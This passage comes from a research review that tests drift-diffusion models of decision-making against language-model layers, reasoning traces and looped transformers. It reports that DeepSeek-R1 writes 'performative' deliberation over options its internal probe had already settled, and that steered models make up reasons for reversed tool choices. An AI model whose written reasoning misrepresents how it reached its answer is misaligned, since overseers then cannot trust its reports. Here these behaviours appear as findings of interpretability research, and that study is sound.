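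How little the layer moved is more damaging to the drift-diffusion model. Under that model, weaker evidence should take longer to reach a threshold. But in Qwen3-4B the layer was 25 on all four question sets, although final accuracy ranged from 86% on the common-sense set to 41% on graduate-level science. In Granite, a model from IBM, it was 32 on three sets and 33 on the science questions. Llama-3.1-8B is a partial exception, at layer 18 on three sets and 23 on the science questions. That difference could be noise, since each set had only 100 questions and the model's final accuracy on the science set was 32%. Further training of two of the models didn't move the layer, and neither did changing the number of options from three to five. Individual questions can still settle earlier or later than the average, and whether those differences match how long people take to answer is a separate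 question.

The term "hard decision" suits Qwen better than the other models. It refers to the layer where the answer's average rank improves most, but even a network that improves gradually has such a layer, so the definition alone does not imply a jump. In Llama-3.1-8B, tested on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, the eventual answer's average rank improved only from 2.72 to 1.97 at this layer (1 is the top rank). Accuracy rose from 25% to 45% there, and reached 59% by the end.

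It is also unclear what the letters measure. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that the boundary was sharper with letters or ordinary numerals as labels than with Roman numerals. Rana cites work in which models first choose an option by its content and then attach the letter. If so, chance performance before layer 25 would show only that the model hadn't yet turned its choice into a letter, and it could have been choosing gradually between the options without this being detected.

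### Do longer problems take more layers?

Curth and colleagues controlled difficulty more tightly with their family stories, which require chaining between two and ten relations. Each story ends just before the answer, a single word such as "grandson", so the model has to work it out in one forward pass. Under the logit lens, family words became readable about two thirds of the way through the network in every model size they tried, from 120 million to 14 billion parameters.

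In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer whatever the length of the story. In the largest, including Phi-4-Reasoning and Llama-3.1-8B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. This is the closest parallel across layers to a drift rate that depends on the evidence, but it is imperfect. A lower drift rate produces a slower climb from the same starting time, whereas Curth and colleagues describe a later start, which in the drift-diffusion model would be a longer non-decision time. That would make sense if a ten-relation story takes more work before there is any answer to favour. Every relation in the story is stated outright, so its evidence isn't weak in the way that a few coherent dots are weak.

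Their patching experiments complicate this further, because information about a changed relation word left that word's position at an earlier layer in longer stories than in shorter ones. On average it also reached the final position earlier, although this second effect did not appear in stories with a wider range of relations.

They then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories. When training could adjust only the attention weights, the models solved stories of every length at similar depths. When it could adjust every weight, the models reached the right answer in later layers on longer stories, most clearly in the larger networks. These fully retrained models are the clearest example of a network learning to use more layers on harder problems, but they lost their general ability to model language and did worse on stories longer than those they had trained on. Curth and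 colleagues suggest that an ordinary language model can't use its early layers for reasoning because it needs them to assemble tokens into words.

### One quantity, moving one way

The drift-diffusion model also requires a single decision variable that, on average, keeps moving in the same direction. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) compares closely matched pairs of prompts and reports a "wrong-dip" in models' internal preferences between 25% and 90% of the way through the network. Noise can make a single path dip toward the wrong answer before recovering, but it cancels out in an average over many items, so a constant drift toward the right answer can't produce a dip in that average. A systematic dip would mean that the drift changes sign partway through the network, which is possible when every layer has its own weights but isn't part of the standard drift-diffusion model.

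It is harder to say whether a single variable is enough to describe the build-up. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* estimates how many independent directions the internal states of 28 models occupy as they answer multiple-choice questions. The count is low in early layers, grows in the middle ones and shrinks again later, so a description with a single variable seems most natural near the end.

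In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) gave models 300 prompts followed by either the right answer or a wrong one, such as 911 or 999 as the emergency number in the United States. He measured how far each answer moved the model's internal vector, and in which direction. In the three models that showed an effect, right and wrong answers moved it by the same distance, to within 3%, but in different directions. In the two larger ones, the cosine of the angle between these directions fell to between 0.65 and 0.69 halfway through the network. Marín concludes that these models encode correctness as direction and not as signal strength. That is compatible with a single decision variable, because two vectors of equal length can still give very different values when multiplied by u. Marín also supplied the answers himself, so the experiment is more about how models process an answer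 than how they choose one.

### How much depends on the readout

Other measurements across layers are smooth. Rana points out that in networks trained to sort inputs into categories, the categories separate by a roughly constant factor at every layer. That result comes from different networks, not from classifiers fitted to the four language models. *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (He and Su, 2024) reports much the same for language models, from GPT-1 to Llama 3. He and Su fitted a new linear regression at each layer to predict the next token, and the share of variance left unexplained shrank by nearly the same factor from each layer to the next. The logarithm of that share fell almost in a straight line, with correlations between −0.983 and −0.997.

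However, this regression predicts the token's index number in the vocabulary, as if token 5,000 lay halfway between tokens 4,000 and 6,000, so it doesn't track a preference between answers. A layer can improve the prediction without bringing the model closer to "Springfield" than to "Chicago". The total improvement can also be small. He and Su give a factor of 0.993 per layer for GPT-1, which has twelve layers, so all the layers after the first remove only about 7% of the variance that the first left unexplained.

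The readout also matters for the start of the process. Curth and colleagues summarise a view called "guess, then refine", in which early layers guess statistically likely tokens and later layers revise the guesses using the context. Under the tuned lens, the top predictions in early layers are mostly very common words. In Llama-3-8B, final predictions such as "the" first reach the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs reach it closer to layer 20. On multiple-choice questions, the available options rise to the top in the first half of the network, and the model settles on one in the second half.

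In drift-diffusion terms, the early preference for common words would be a biased starting point, and the layers that bring up the options would count as non-decision time. This reading makes the drift-diffusion model easier to defend, since only the later layers then have to fit it. The biased start may come partly from the tuned lens and its built-in constant, since common words are a minority of the early predictions under the logit lens.

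The readouts are more consistent about where the answer appears than about whether it appears gradually. In Llama-3.1-8B, the preferred letter emerges most sharply at layer 18 of 32 on most question sets, and family words become readable about two thirds of the way through the layers. Both points fall within Rana's range of 47 to 71%. When the readout tracks particular answers, the evidence is mostly against a buildup in many small steps across layers, especially in Qwen3-4B and on Rana's questions about names. The evidence for gradual buildup comes from a regression that doesn't track answers.

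The remaining tests either support a gradual build-up across layers slightly more or have no result yet. The larger models' results on the family stories partly support a drift that rises with the strength of the evidence, if a later start can count as lower drift. Independence is undecided for any version in which drift varies between prompts. Ranks, accuracy and distances can't show whether the variance of the score gap grows in proportion to the number of layers, or whether the gap levels off at the same height on every prompt. Testing either would require tracking the gap itself, separately for each question, through the ten or so layers after the jump.

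## Does the layer at which a model settles predict how long people take?

A model may settle earlier on some questions than on others, even though the answer can appear at the same layer on easy and hard sets of questions. If a forward pass resembles a human decision, people should be slower on the questions where the model settles later. Comparing the settling layer with human response times tests one prediction of the drift-diffusion model, that decisions take longer when the evidence is weaker.

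### Chicago before Springfield

Hu and colleagues compared people with 18 language models and two image models across six kinds of task. In many of their items, a tempting wrong answer competes with the right one, such as Chicago with Springfield for the capital of Illinois, or "fish" with "mammal" for a whale. On these items, the models tended to favour the tempting answer at first, and the right answer overtook it in later layers. Time to decision is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead, so it marks the end of this reversal. Change of mind measures the reversal's size.

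The drift-diffusion model could treat Chicago's early lead as a biased starting point. In the first worked case (v = 0.5, s = 1, a = 1.5), moving the start halfway toward the wrong threshold cuts accuracy from 82% to 56%. Correct answers then take 2.4 units on average instead of 1.9, while errors take 1.1. So people who answer "Springfield" should be slow and people who answer "Chicago" should be quick. Hu and colleagues analysed human timing only on correct trials, so they did not test whether "Chicago" answers are quick.

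For the capitals, 56 people typed their answers to 42 questions, and another 41 people chose between the right city and the tempting wrong one. For the animals, Hu and colleagues reused an experiment in which 108 people moved a computer mouse toward one of two categories. A path that bends toward "fish" before ending at "mammal" is a sign of hesitation.

A hard question can make a model's prediction uncertain and a person slow, so final-layer measures may already predict human response times. Hu and colleagues therefore began with a regression on four of them: the uncertainty of the model's prediction, and the right answer's rank, log probability, and lead over the wrong answer. They then added one layer-by-layer measure at a time and computed a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the human data favour the larger regression. In many cases the added measure improved the prediction, including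 change of mind and time to decision.

The size of the gain varies with the model, the task and the human measure, and many pairings explain almost no variance. The text tasks involved 14 layer-by-layer measures, 18 language models and 16 human measures. That makes about 4,000 comparisons, so chance alone would produce some improvements. Several of the 14 measures are sums over all the layers, so a gain from one of those doesn't show when the model settled.

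Larger models did not consistently predict people better. They were better on choosing between capitals and judging logical arguments but worse on the animal task, and the benefit of size levelled off on typing capitals. The models ranged from 12 to 126 layers, and nothing in these results suggests that a layer corresponds to a fixed number of milliseconds.

### Thirty-one milliseconds per layer

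In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) showed people three pictures, two of one object from different angles and one of a different object, and asked which was the odd one out. They gave the same pictures to VGGT, an image transformer trained to recover depth and camera position from several views of a scene. VGGT's solution layer is the earliest of its 24 layers at which it picks the right picture and keeps that choice through the remaining layers. People took about 31 milliseconds longer for each layer later that VGGT reached its solution, with a correlation of 0.796 between solution layer and response time.

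Bonnen and colleagues calculated that correlation after grouping the trials by solution layer and averaging the response times in each group. Their reported statistics imply just 19 groups. They also give a correlation of 0.159 after controlling for the model's confidence. Its p-value implies about 1,500 data points, so it was probably calculated from individual sets of pictures. Squaring the two correlations shows that solution layer explains 63% of the variance between the 19 averages, but only 2.5% of the variance between picture sets that confidence leaves unexplained.

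Averaging alone could account for most of that gap. If 1,500 individual points have a correlation of 0.16, splitting them into 19 equal groups by solution layer and averaging each group cancels most of the noise and raises the expected correlation to about 0.8. The trend across layers looks real, but the solution layer is a very weak predictor of how long people will need for any one set of pictures.

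These decisions were also slow, with group averages of 3.2 to 4.2 seconds, well above the 1 to 1.5 seconds to which Ratcliff and McKoon restrict the drift-diffusion model. The solution layer can only help explain the difference of about a second between the fastest and slowest groups. People look back and forth between the pictures, while the network processes them in a single pass. Bonnen and colleagues accept that the match may arise because the same trials are hard for both, and not because both solve them the same way.

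### Early layers and fast reading

Researchers who study reading have tested which layer's predictions best match human effort. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to 21 models and the tuned lens to 14 of them. At every layer, they computed each word's surprisal, the negative log of the probability that the layer gives to the word. They measured how much adding this surprisal improved a prediction of human effort that already used word length, word frequency and the surprisal of the two preceding words.

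One collection of stories had two kinds of human data. In self-paced reading, people press a button to see the next word. In the maze task, they choose which of two words continues the sentence. Under the logit lens, the improvement in log likelihood for self-paced reading fell from 23.6 thousandths in the first fifth of the layers to 7.1 in the last fifth. For the maze task, it rose from 1.6 to 31.8. How long people's eyes first rest on a word, around 200 milliseconds, mostly followed the self-paced reading pattern. The N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, was closer to the maze task.

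Brain recordings show a similar order. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path as the human brain* (Raugel, Rapin et al., 2025) compared 17 language models with the brain activity of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. Early layers corresponded best to early brain responses, and deeper layers to later ones.

The drift-diffusion model predicts that, within one kind of measurement, the words that take a network more layers should take people longer. These results compare different kinds of measurement, so they don't test that prediction. Kuribayashi and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require evidence to accumulate. Early layers make little use of context, and their predictions resemble those of a simple model that sees only the preceding word. The maze task requires people to use more context, so later layers fit it better. The pattern also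 did not clearly extend to other measures, including the P600, a brain response that comes after the N400.

In a follow-up, *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) studied sentences whose grammar is temporarily ambiguous, which gets closer to the difficulty of individual items. Later layers gave better estimates of the extra effort of reading these sentences than early layers did, but the estimates were still too low. The maze task would suit a direct test because it times people's choices between two words. A researcher could check whether the layer at which the model settles on one of the words predicts how long people take to choose.

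### Settling without stopping

Even if the settling layer correlated strongly with human response time, there would still be a basic objection to comparing them. A person's response time depends partly on when they stop deciding, whereas all these transformers run every layer on every input, and settling on an answer does not trigger anything in the network.

Settling time can track difficulty even without a threshold. If we remove both thresholds from the drift-diffusion equation and let x run indefinitely, the average time at which x last changes sign is s²/v². With s = 1, that is 1 unit for a drift of 1 and 4 units for a drift of 0.5. Harder items have lower drift, so they settle later. People are also slower on harder items, so the two times correlate even though only people have a stopping rule.

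Controlling for difficulty removes this problem only if the measure of difficulty is good. Bonnen and colleagues used the model's confidence, which is an imperfect guide to how hard people find a set of pictures. The remaining correlation of 0.159 could come from differences in difficulty that confidence doesn't measure.

A network can reproduce human patterns of response time without a threshold. In *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent network, which applies the same connections at every time step, to judge whether two dots lie on the same object. As a substitute for response time, they added up the network's uncertainty over the whole run. This total grew with the distance between the dots, as human response times do. They left transformers out of the comparison, partly because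 they saw no dynamics in transformers from which to derive a response time.

*3D Shape Perception Integrates Intuitive Physics and Analysis-by-Synthesis* (2023) does use a stopping criterion. Its model improves its interpretation of a shape over many iterations, and the researchers counted how many it needed to match people's average accuracy in the same condition. This count corresponded closely to human response times, although the researchers had fitted nothing to those times. But the model could not use this criterion to decide when to stop, because computing accuracy requires knowing the right answer.

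### Networks that vary their depth

Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, trained a recurrent image classifier that runs for five steps and learns how much weight to give each step's answer. Training penalised it for relying on later steps. It relied on them more when part of an image was hidden, and across individual images its reliance on later steps had a correlation of 0.299 with human response times. Controlling for image difficulty lowered this only to 0.258. Butkus and colleagues also added random noise to the network's internal state at every step. But the network runs all five steps and blends their answers instead of stopping early, so its "time" is an average over the steps, weighted by how much it relied on each.

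Looped language models, also called recurrent-depth models, come closer to a real stopping time. They apply one block of layers again and again. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026) writes the basic version as

h^(m) = F(h^(m−1))

where h^(m) is the vector at one token position after loop m and F is the same block every time. The model can turn this vector into next-token probabilities after any loop. Because every loop uses the same weights, a constant drift is more plausible here than in an ordinary transformer. One such model, Huginn, also feeds the original input back in at every loop. This is a little like looking at the dots again, except that the dots are exactly the same each time.

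It matters whether the model or the person running it sets the number of loops. With Huginn, the person sets it, which makes the task a fixed-deadline one. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) used 16 loops. Ouro repeats its whole stack of 48 layers, and a learned exit gate can choose the number of loops for each token. Its training used four loops, so within that range its "response time" has only four possible values, too few to show much of the shape of a response time distribution. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) points out that researchers in some earlier experiments matched the number of loops to the complexity of each problem. A correlation between depth and difficulty in such a model would result from the researchers' choice.

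Other exit rules halt the model when its state stops changing. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (2025) proposes a rule that exits when two successive updates are nearly the same. In a model resembling GPT-2, this rule balanced speed and quality better than either exiting when the update itself is small or exiting when the output probabilities barely change.

None of these three rules is a threshold in the drift-diffusion sense, because they respond to how much something is changing, not to how much evidence there is. Suppose the score gap starts at 0, approaches 4 on an easy question and 1 on a hard one, and covers half the remaining distance in each loop. A rule that exits when the gap moves by less than 0.1 stops the hard question after four loops, at a gap of 0.94, and the easy one after six, at 3.94. A threshold at 0.9 would stop the easy question after one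 loop and the hard one after four. The convergence rule therefore reverses the order that the drift-diffusion model predicts. If hard questions converged more slowly, they could take longer than easy ones, as they do for people, but the questions would still not stop at a common gap.

The rule that compares successive updates can also fail when the updates are equal. If the gap rose by exactly 0.5 in every loop, a rule applied to the gap would exit after the second loop, however little evidence there was, because the first two updates would be identical. Real looped models do not seem to behave like that. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics* reports that updates within a looped block become smaller and increasingly change direction, so that the vector spirals around a nearby point. If the score gap does the same, its average step shrinks from loop to loop, whereas the drift-diffusion model keeps the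 average step constant until the process stops.

A learned gate might do better, since training could teach it to exit once one answer is far enough ahead. It could equally learn to exit when further loops no longer help. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) examines how training shapes the successive states and how exit rules use them to trade computation against quality. Researchers could test whether such a gate is a threshold by recording the score gap when it exits on easy and hard questions. A threshold would give about the same gap on both, but take more loops on the hard ones. Even a gate that passed this test would, without added noise, always exit after the same loop on the same prompt, so it could not reproduce the variation in one person's response times on the same item.

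## Does the answer emerge gradually or suddenly as a model reasons in text?

Evidence seems more likely to accumulate in written reasoning than across the model's layers, because written reasoning is randomly sampled and varies in length. The answer does emerge gradually when averaged over many questions, but it looks much more abrupt in single texts.

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut the reasoning of five models into tenths and forced an answer after each tenth. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with all of it. The probability of the eventual answer also rose. But Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell in the last tenth, because by then it had often put its answer in a box, and this formatting pushed the forced answer toward option A.

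The gains came from the content of the text. Across both question sets, the models' own reasoning raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points. The same number of random tokens changed accuracy by about 4 points in either direction, and reasoning about a different question mostly lowered it. The model's own words in shuffled order added at most 11 points. So, on average, the written text does supply evidence, even though the model wrote it.

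Since such an average can hide jumps, the individual texts matter more.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made three models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4) give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. They used four problem sets covering competition maths at two levels, logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond. They measured confidence as the probability of the answer's first token. For gpt-oss-20b on maths problems, the largest rise in confidence over one sentence was a median of 4.6 times the second largest (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 4.9, 3,119 texts).

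They call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. In Gemma it came after 13 to 23% of the tokens, depending on the problem set, and in gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%.

Confidence has a largest rise in every text, so finding a boundary there doesn't show that the answer emerged suddenly. Confidence after the boundary is better evidence. Scalena and colleagues report that, in every text they analysed, it stayed above the midpoint between its value with no reasoning and its value with all the reasoning. A random walk that continued past the boundary would sometimes fall back below that midpoint.

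However, they had already excluded texts where the model answered correctly without any reasoning, where reasoning raised confidence by less than 0.5, or where two different answers began with the same token. They sampled 16 texts per problem, or about 8,000 for the 500 problems in the main maths set, so the ratio of 4.6 describes at most 40% of them. A text in which confidence rose by 0.5, spread evenly over 20 sentences, would still be included and have a ratio of 1, so the exclusions don't create the jumps. But they remove texts where the model had the right answer from the start, so the results can't show how often a model commits partway through.

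### What ratio would a random walk give?

Scalena and colleagues don't compare their ratio with that of a random walk, which can be roughly estimated. If the score gap changes by an independent, normally distributed amount with each sentence, the largest rise over 20 to 50 sentences is typically only 1.2 to 1.3 times the second largest. Adding drift toward the answer brings the ratio closer to 1.

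That calculation is for the score gap, but the reported ratio is for probabilities, and a steady rise in the gap looks steeper in the middle when converted to probability. If the gap climbs by 1 with every sentence, from far below zero to far above it, the largest rise in probability is typically 1.1 times the second largest. The ratio is 2.0 for a climb of 3 per sentence and 4.4 for a climb of 6. To match the observed ratio, a steady climb would have to multiply the odds by about 400 with every sentence, which is fast enough that confidence can go from 5% to 95% in a single sentence.

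Adding noise to a slower process doesn't easily produce a high ratio. If the gap falls back below zero and recovers, the text contains a second rise about as large as the first, and the ratio drops toward 1. Without a threshold, a random walk that moves up or down by the same amount with each sentence crosses zero upward only once in most runs if more than two thirds of its moves are upward. A threshold just above zero would also prevent a second crossing, because the walk would stop there.

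The ratio is therefore strong evidence against slow accumulation over many sentences, at least in the texts that weren't excluded. But it is compatible with a random walk that takes very large steps and stops soon after crossing the decision boundary, or with a gradual climb within the one decisive sentence.

Maths problems may make sudden jumps more likely in any case. Scalena and colleagues note that when forced to answer early, Gemma often gave a partial result, such as 21 where the full calculation was 21 + 56 − 7 = 70. The 21 is a step towards 70, not an alternative to it as "left" is to "right". There may be no answer for evidence to favour until the calculation is finished, in which case most of the text would count as non-decision time in the drift-diffusion model. Multiple-choice questions would be a fairer test because the options are known from the start.

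The wrong answers along the way are also too regular to be simple noise, which would produce different reversals in each run. When gpt-oss-20b solved the same maths problem several times, two of its texts typically shared most of their confident intermediate answers (median overlap 0.71, where 1 means identical sets). The shared answers also tended to appear at similar points in the text.

### Changing the numbers

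Scalena and colleagues came close to testing whether evidence still has an effect after a threshold, using gpt-oss-20b on problems from AIME 2025, a hard maths competition. They changed some of the numbers in the model's reasoning by up to 5 in either direction, then forced it to answer. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

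The comparison is uneven, though. When they altered the early numbers, they also cut the text off at the boundary, so the model had no chance to correct the errors. When they altered the later numbers, they left the early part intact, which they had already found was enough to produce the answer. Altering the early numbers while keeping the rest of the text would show how much of the difference comes from the boundary.

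The 72% also fits poorly with a strict threshold, since changes after the boundary overturned more than a quarter of the answers. One possible explanation is that some of the altered numbers were later restatements of the answer itself, which the model copied without accumulating any new evidence.

### One model, many kinds of path

The results of the rollout studies are more varied. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested sixteen open models, with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters, on two sets of arithmetic word problems, one of algebra problems and one of school science questions. Every 16 tokens, they sampled 16 continuations and recorded the answers. They counted how often the leading answer switched. They also measured directness, the net change in the answer probabilities from start to finish divided by the total movement along the way, so a path that goes straight to its final state has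 a directness of 1. They defined commitment time as the fraction of the text after which one answer always keeps at least 80% of the continuations.

Differences between texts that the same model wrote for the same problem set accounted for 60% of the variance in switching, 64% in commitment time and 67% in directness. Commitment times within one model and problem set had a standard deviation of 0.32 of the text's length. Times spread evenly from start to finish would have a standard deviation of 0.29, so the commitment times must tend to bunch near the two ends, with the model committing almost at once in some texts and only as it finishes in others.

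A drift-diffusion process would also produce widely varying times. But the researchers sampled only one text per question, so their figures can't separate differences in difficulty (drift) from chance differences between runs of the same question (noise).

Sampling error also makes commitment look later than it is. Suppose the true probability of an answer stays at 0.9 throughout. With 16 continuations at each point, the estimate falls below 0.8 about 7% of the time. In a text with 15 measuring points, the chance of at least one such drop is about two in three, and each drop moves the measured commitment to a later point. The same error adds false movement to the estimates, which lowers directness.

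Their comparison of sampling temperatures is a more interesting test. Temperature controls how randomly each token is chosen, so it resembles the noise s. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 in four language models delayed commitment on average. The drift-diffusion model predicts the opposite, because more noise carries x to a threshold sooner. In the first worked case (v = 0.5, a = 1.5), raising s from 1 to 1.5 cuts the mean decision time from 1.9 units to about 1.0. If there is no threshold and commitment is just the last time the lead changes, the same increase in noise delays it from 4 units to 9 on average. The result therefore looks more like wandering without a threshold. But a higher temperature also makes the continuations used for the measurement more varied, so 80% agreement is harder to reach and the result isn't decisive.

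The most accurate pairings of model and problem set concentrated their movement in fewer steps than average, while those with the shortest texts spread it more evenly. Some of this difference comes from the measure, whose lowest possible value is about 0.25 for the shortest texts (56 tokens on average) and 0.07 for texts from the most accurate pairings (240 tokens on average).

### Answers that never change

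In many texts the leading answer never changes. Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B changed its forced answer in only 32% of queries, and that it wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. These averages vary widely between tasks. The figures below count every change, however brief, and the last column covers only texts with at least one change.

| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Answer never changes | Changes per text | Reasoning left after the last change |
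|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98% | 0.2 | 41% |
| Multiple choice | 59% | 3.6 | 36% |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 0.9 | 65% |
| Numerical answers | 19% | 7.2 | 43% |

On three harder sets, the answer never changed in 27 to 39% of texts, but it changed 11 to 14 times on average. For GPQA Diamond, 46% of the reasoning came after the last change, close to the half expected from a random walk with no drift. For AIME 2026 it was 16%, so the model often changed its answer near the end.

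A model's answer can stay the same throughout its reasoning even if the model hadn't decided before it began to write. A forced answer shows only which option leads, and a small lead can easily survive. With drift v = 0.5 and noise s = 1, a process that starts 1 unit above zero, equivalent to odds of only about 2.7 to 1, never falls below zero in at least 63% of runs.

Boppana and colleagues also measured how strong the preference was, by training probes on the internal vectors of DeepSeek-R1. In 215 of 522 texts on MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions, the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90% from the first step to the last. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave one answer a probability above 90% from the beginning, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues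 call such reasoning performative.

It was much rarer on hard questions. The researchers compared how fast the probe's accuracy rose over the text with how fast a second language model could pick up the answer from the text alone. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the two rates was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, where the answer became readable in the text about as fast as inside the model. For GPT-OSS-120B, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, respectively. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, larger models also held the answer earlier on the exam questions.

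Scalena and colleagues conclude instead that model family matters more than task difficulty. But they excluded every text where the model was right without reasoning, and those easy cases are what set the exam questions apart in the other study, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

Expressions of doubt in the text are some evidence that the model was unsure at some point, but they do not reliably show when. Scalena and colleagues found that sentences opening with words such as "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it. Boppana and colleagues found that reconsiderations, backtracking and sudden realisations were less than half as common in texts where the probe's confidence was high throughout (2.0 per 100 steps against 4.5). They found no consistent link, however, between the timing of these remarks and shifts in the probe's confidence.

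The difference between easy and hard questions only partly fits the drift-diffusion model. In that model, all questions start from the same point and evidence accumulates faster for easier ones, but here the easy questions start with one answer already far ahead. A natural explanation is that the measurement starts too late. The language model has processed the whole question before it writes its first token of reasoning, so it may already have accumulated some of the evidence.

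### Watching the score gap token by token

Measuring after each sentence can't show whether the change within the decisive sentence is sudden or gradual, but Zhang and colleagues measured after each token, which can. In their even-or-odd task, the model filled in a fixed template with two partial sums, then the total, then the word "even" or "odd", and finally a yes or no verdict. They treat the gap only as a preference between the listed answers, not as a general belief.

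On the basic version of the task, the lead switched between "yes" and "no" about four times per text before it settled. Commitment, defined as a lasting lead with a gap of at least 2, came 17 tokens before the verdict on average, or 14 tokens if the definition requires a gap of 8. The gap took only about 4 tokens to grow from 2 to 8. It took 1 token when the verdict words were "affirmative" and "negative", and 10 when the task was to compare two sums. A steady climb would need to rise by 6 per sentence to match the ratio in the commitment-boundary study, and here the gap rose that much within a fraction of a sentence.

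The lead of 17 tokens is less impressive than it sounds because the model writes "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict, so the last several tokens of the lead come after the answer is already in the text. The median lead was only 10 tokens, so the model probably commits near the point where the total appears. A sudden rise there would reflect the end of a calculation.

The comparison task, in which the model had to say whether a + b is greater than c + d, is harder to explain this way. The model committed about 5 tokens into its answer, probably before it had written either sum, so it may have been estimating from the numbers in the question. It was right only 84% of the time. In the eight wrong texts that met the definition, it committed 19 tokens before the verdict, while the averages imply about 33 for the right ones. Committing later when wrong matches how people behave on hard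 items, where errors are slower than correct answers, but eight texts are very few.

The model always took its most probable token, so these texts involve no random sampling. The back-and-forth before commitment therefore comes from the content of the text, and the "noise" of the drift-diffusion model would again have to mean differences between questions. The model also had to finish the template whichever answer it preferred, so the task resembles one with a fixed deadline. The gap kept growing after commitment, reaching an average of about 21 in correct texts, and did not stop at a common level.

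The gap may not correspond to one fixed direction inside the model either. A linear readout trained and tested on the same prompt format predicted the gap with a correlation of about 0.95. When Zhang and colleagues trained the readout on other formats and tested it on a reworded prompt, the correlation fell to 0.44. Pushing along the best direction moved the gap by 0.12 on average, compared with a typical gap of 2.6. This reversed the lead in under 2% of cases and changed none of the written verdicts.

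### A decision before the first word?

If a model can have a strong preference before it starts to reason, researchers should be able to read it from the prompt alone. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a software tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. A linear probe was used to predict the eventual choice from the vectors just before the first reasoning token. Given one case that ended in a tool call and one that didn't, the probe scored the tool-call case higher more than 90% of the time for both models on both benchmarks, and more than 95% of the time in three of the four combinations.

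They then tested whether this signal affects the choice. They subtracted the average vector for "no tool" cases from the average for "tool" cases, then added or subtracted a multiple of the difference inside the model. They report that this reversed 7 to 79% of choices, depending on the model and benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest multiples reversed 62% of Qwen3-4B's refusals to call a tool, but only 11% of GLM-Z1-9B's tool calls. Using an unrelated direction instead reversed no choices.

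The models often made up reasons for the new choice. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't. With the push, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100 instead.

In the drift-diffusion model, a preference that exists before reasoning begins could be a biased starting point, which later evidence can overcome. Or x could already have reached a threshold, in which case the reasoning changes nothing. The early probe agreed with a probe at the end of the reasoning a little over 80% of the time, so the apparent choice changed in up to a fifth of cases. This fits a biased start better than a finished decision.

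A third possibility is that the probe detects the evidence for a decision rather than the decision itself. Someone who knows which way the dots will move can predict most of a viewer's choices before the viewer has seen anything. Similarly, the prompt determines whether any available tool fits the request, and this largely determines what a competent model will do. A probe that detects this fit would predict the choice even if the model had not made it yet. In drift-diffusion terms, the probe would be measuring the drift rate.

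Another of their results suggests this. The probes became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to almost perfect accuracy by the end. With a fixed drift rate, x can only become a better predictor of the final choice over time. So the early probe is probably reading something other than a running balance of evidence, or else the information changes format when the model starts to write.

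The steering results are inconclusive because the researchers applied the push while the model wrote as well as while it read the prompt. A constant push at every token acts like a change in drift, whose effect builds up over time, rather than a change in starting point. On the first benchmark, the strongest push reversed 18% of Qwen3-4B's tool calls with reasoning switched off and 49% with it on. For refusals, the figures were 29% and 62%. If the choice were already final, more reasoning should not make the push more effective. An accumulating push would produce this pattern, but reasoning could also make the model easier to sway in other ways.

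Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, found a similar pattern in models that reason through six internal vectors instead of written steps. The models' outputs began to favour an answer before their internal states had settled on it. Erasing a single vector still changed 10 to 20% or more of several models' answers to maths word problems, but usually under 10% of answers to common-sense questions.

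A push applied only while the model reads the prompt would be a cleaner test of the starting-point account. If the push shifts the starting point, its effect should fade as the model reasons for longer, because more evidence can outweigh it, but if it triggers a finished decision, its effect shouldn't depend on the length of the reasoning.

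## Can an answer's probability drift when the model writes its own evidence?

In the drift-diffusion model, the evidence comes from outside and moves x toward one answer on average. A researcher might look for the same drift in written reasoning by measuring an answer's probability at successive points and averaging it over many texts. This method can't detect drift if the probabilities are estimated from rollouts, because the average stays flat however the model reasons.

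### Why a rollout estimate can't drift

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares it to a fair game, in which the money a player can expect to have after the next round equals what the player has now. A martingale can move a long way, but its average movement is zero.

Let p_k be the probability that a text will end in answer A, given its first k tokens. A rollout estimate measures p_k by sampling continuations from that point. Every continuation starts with some next token c, so

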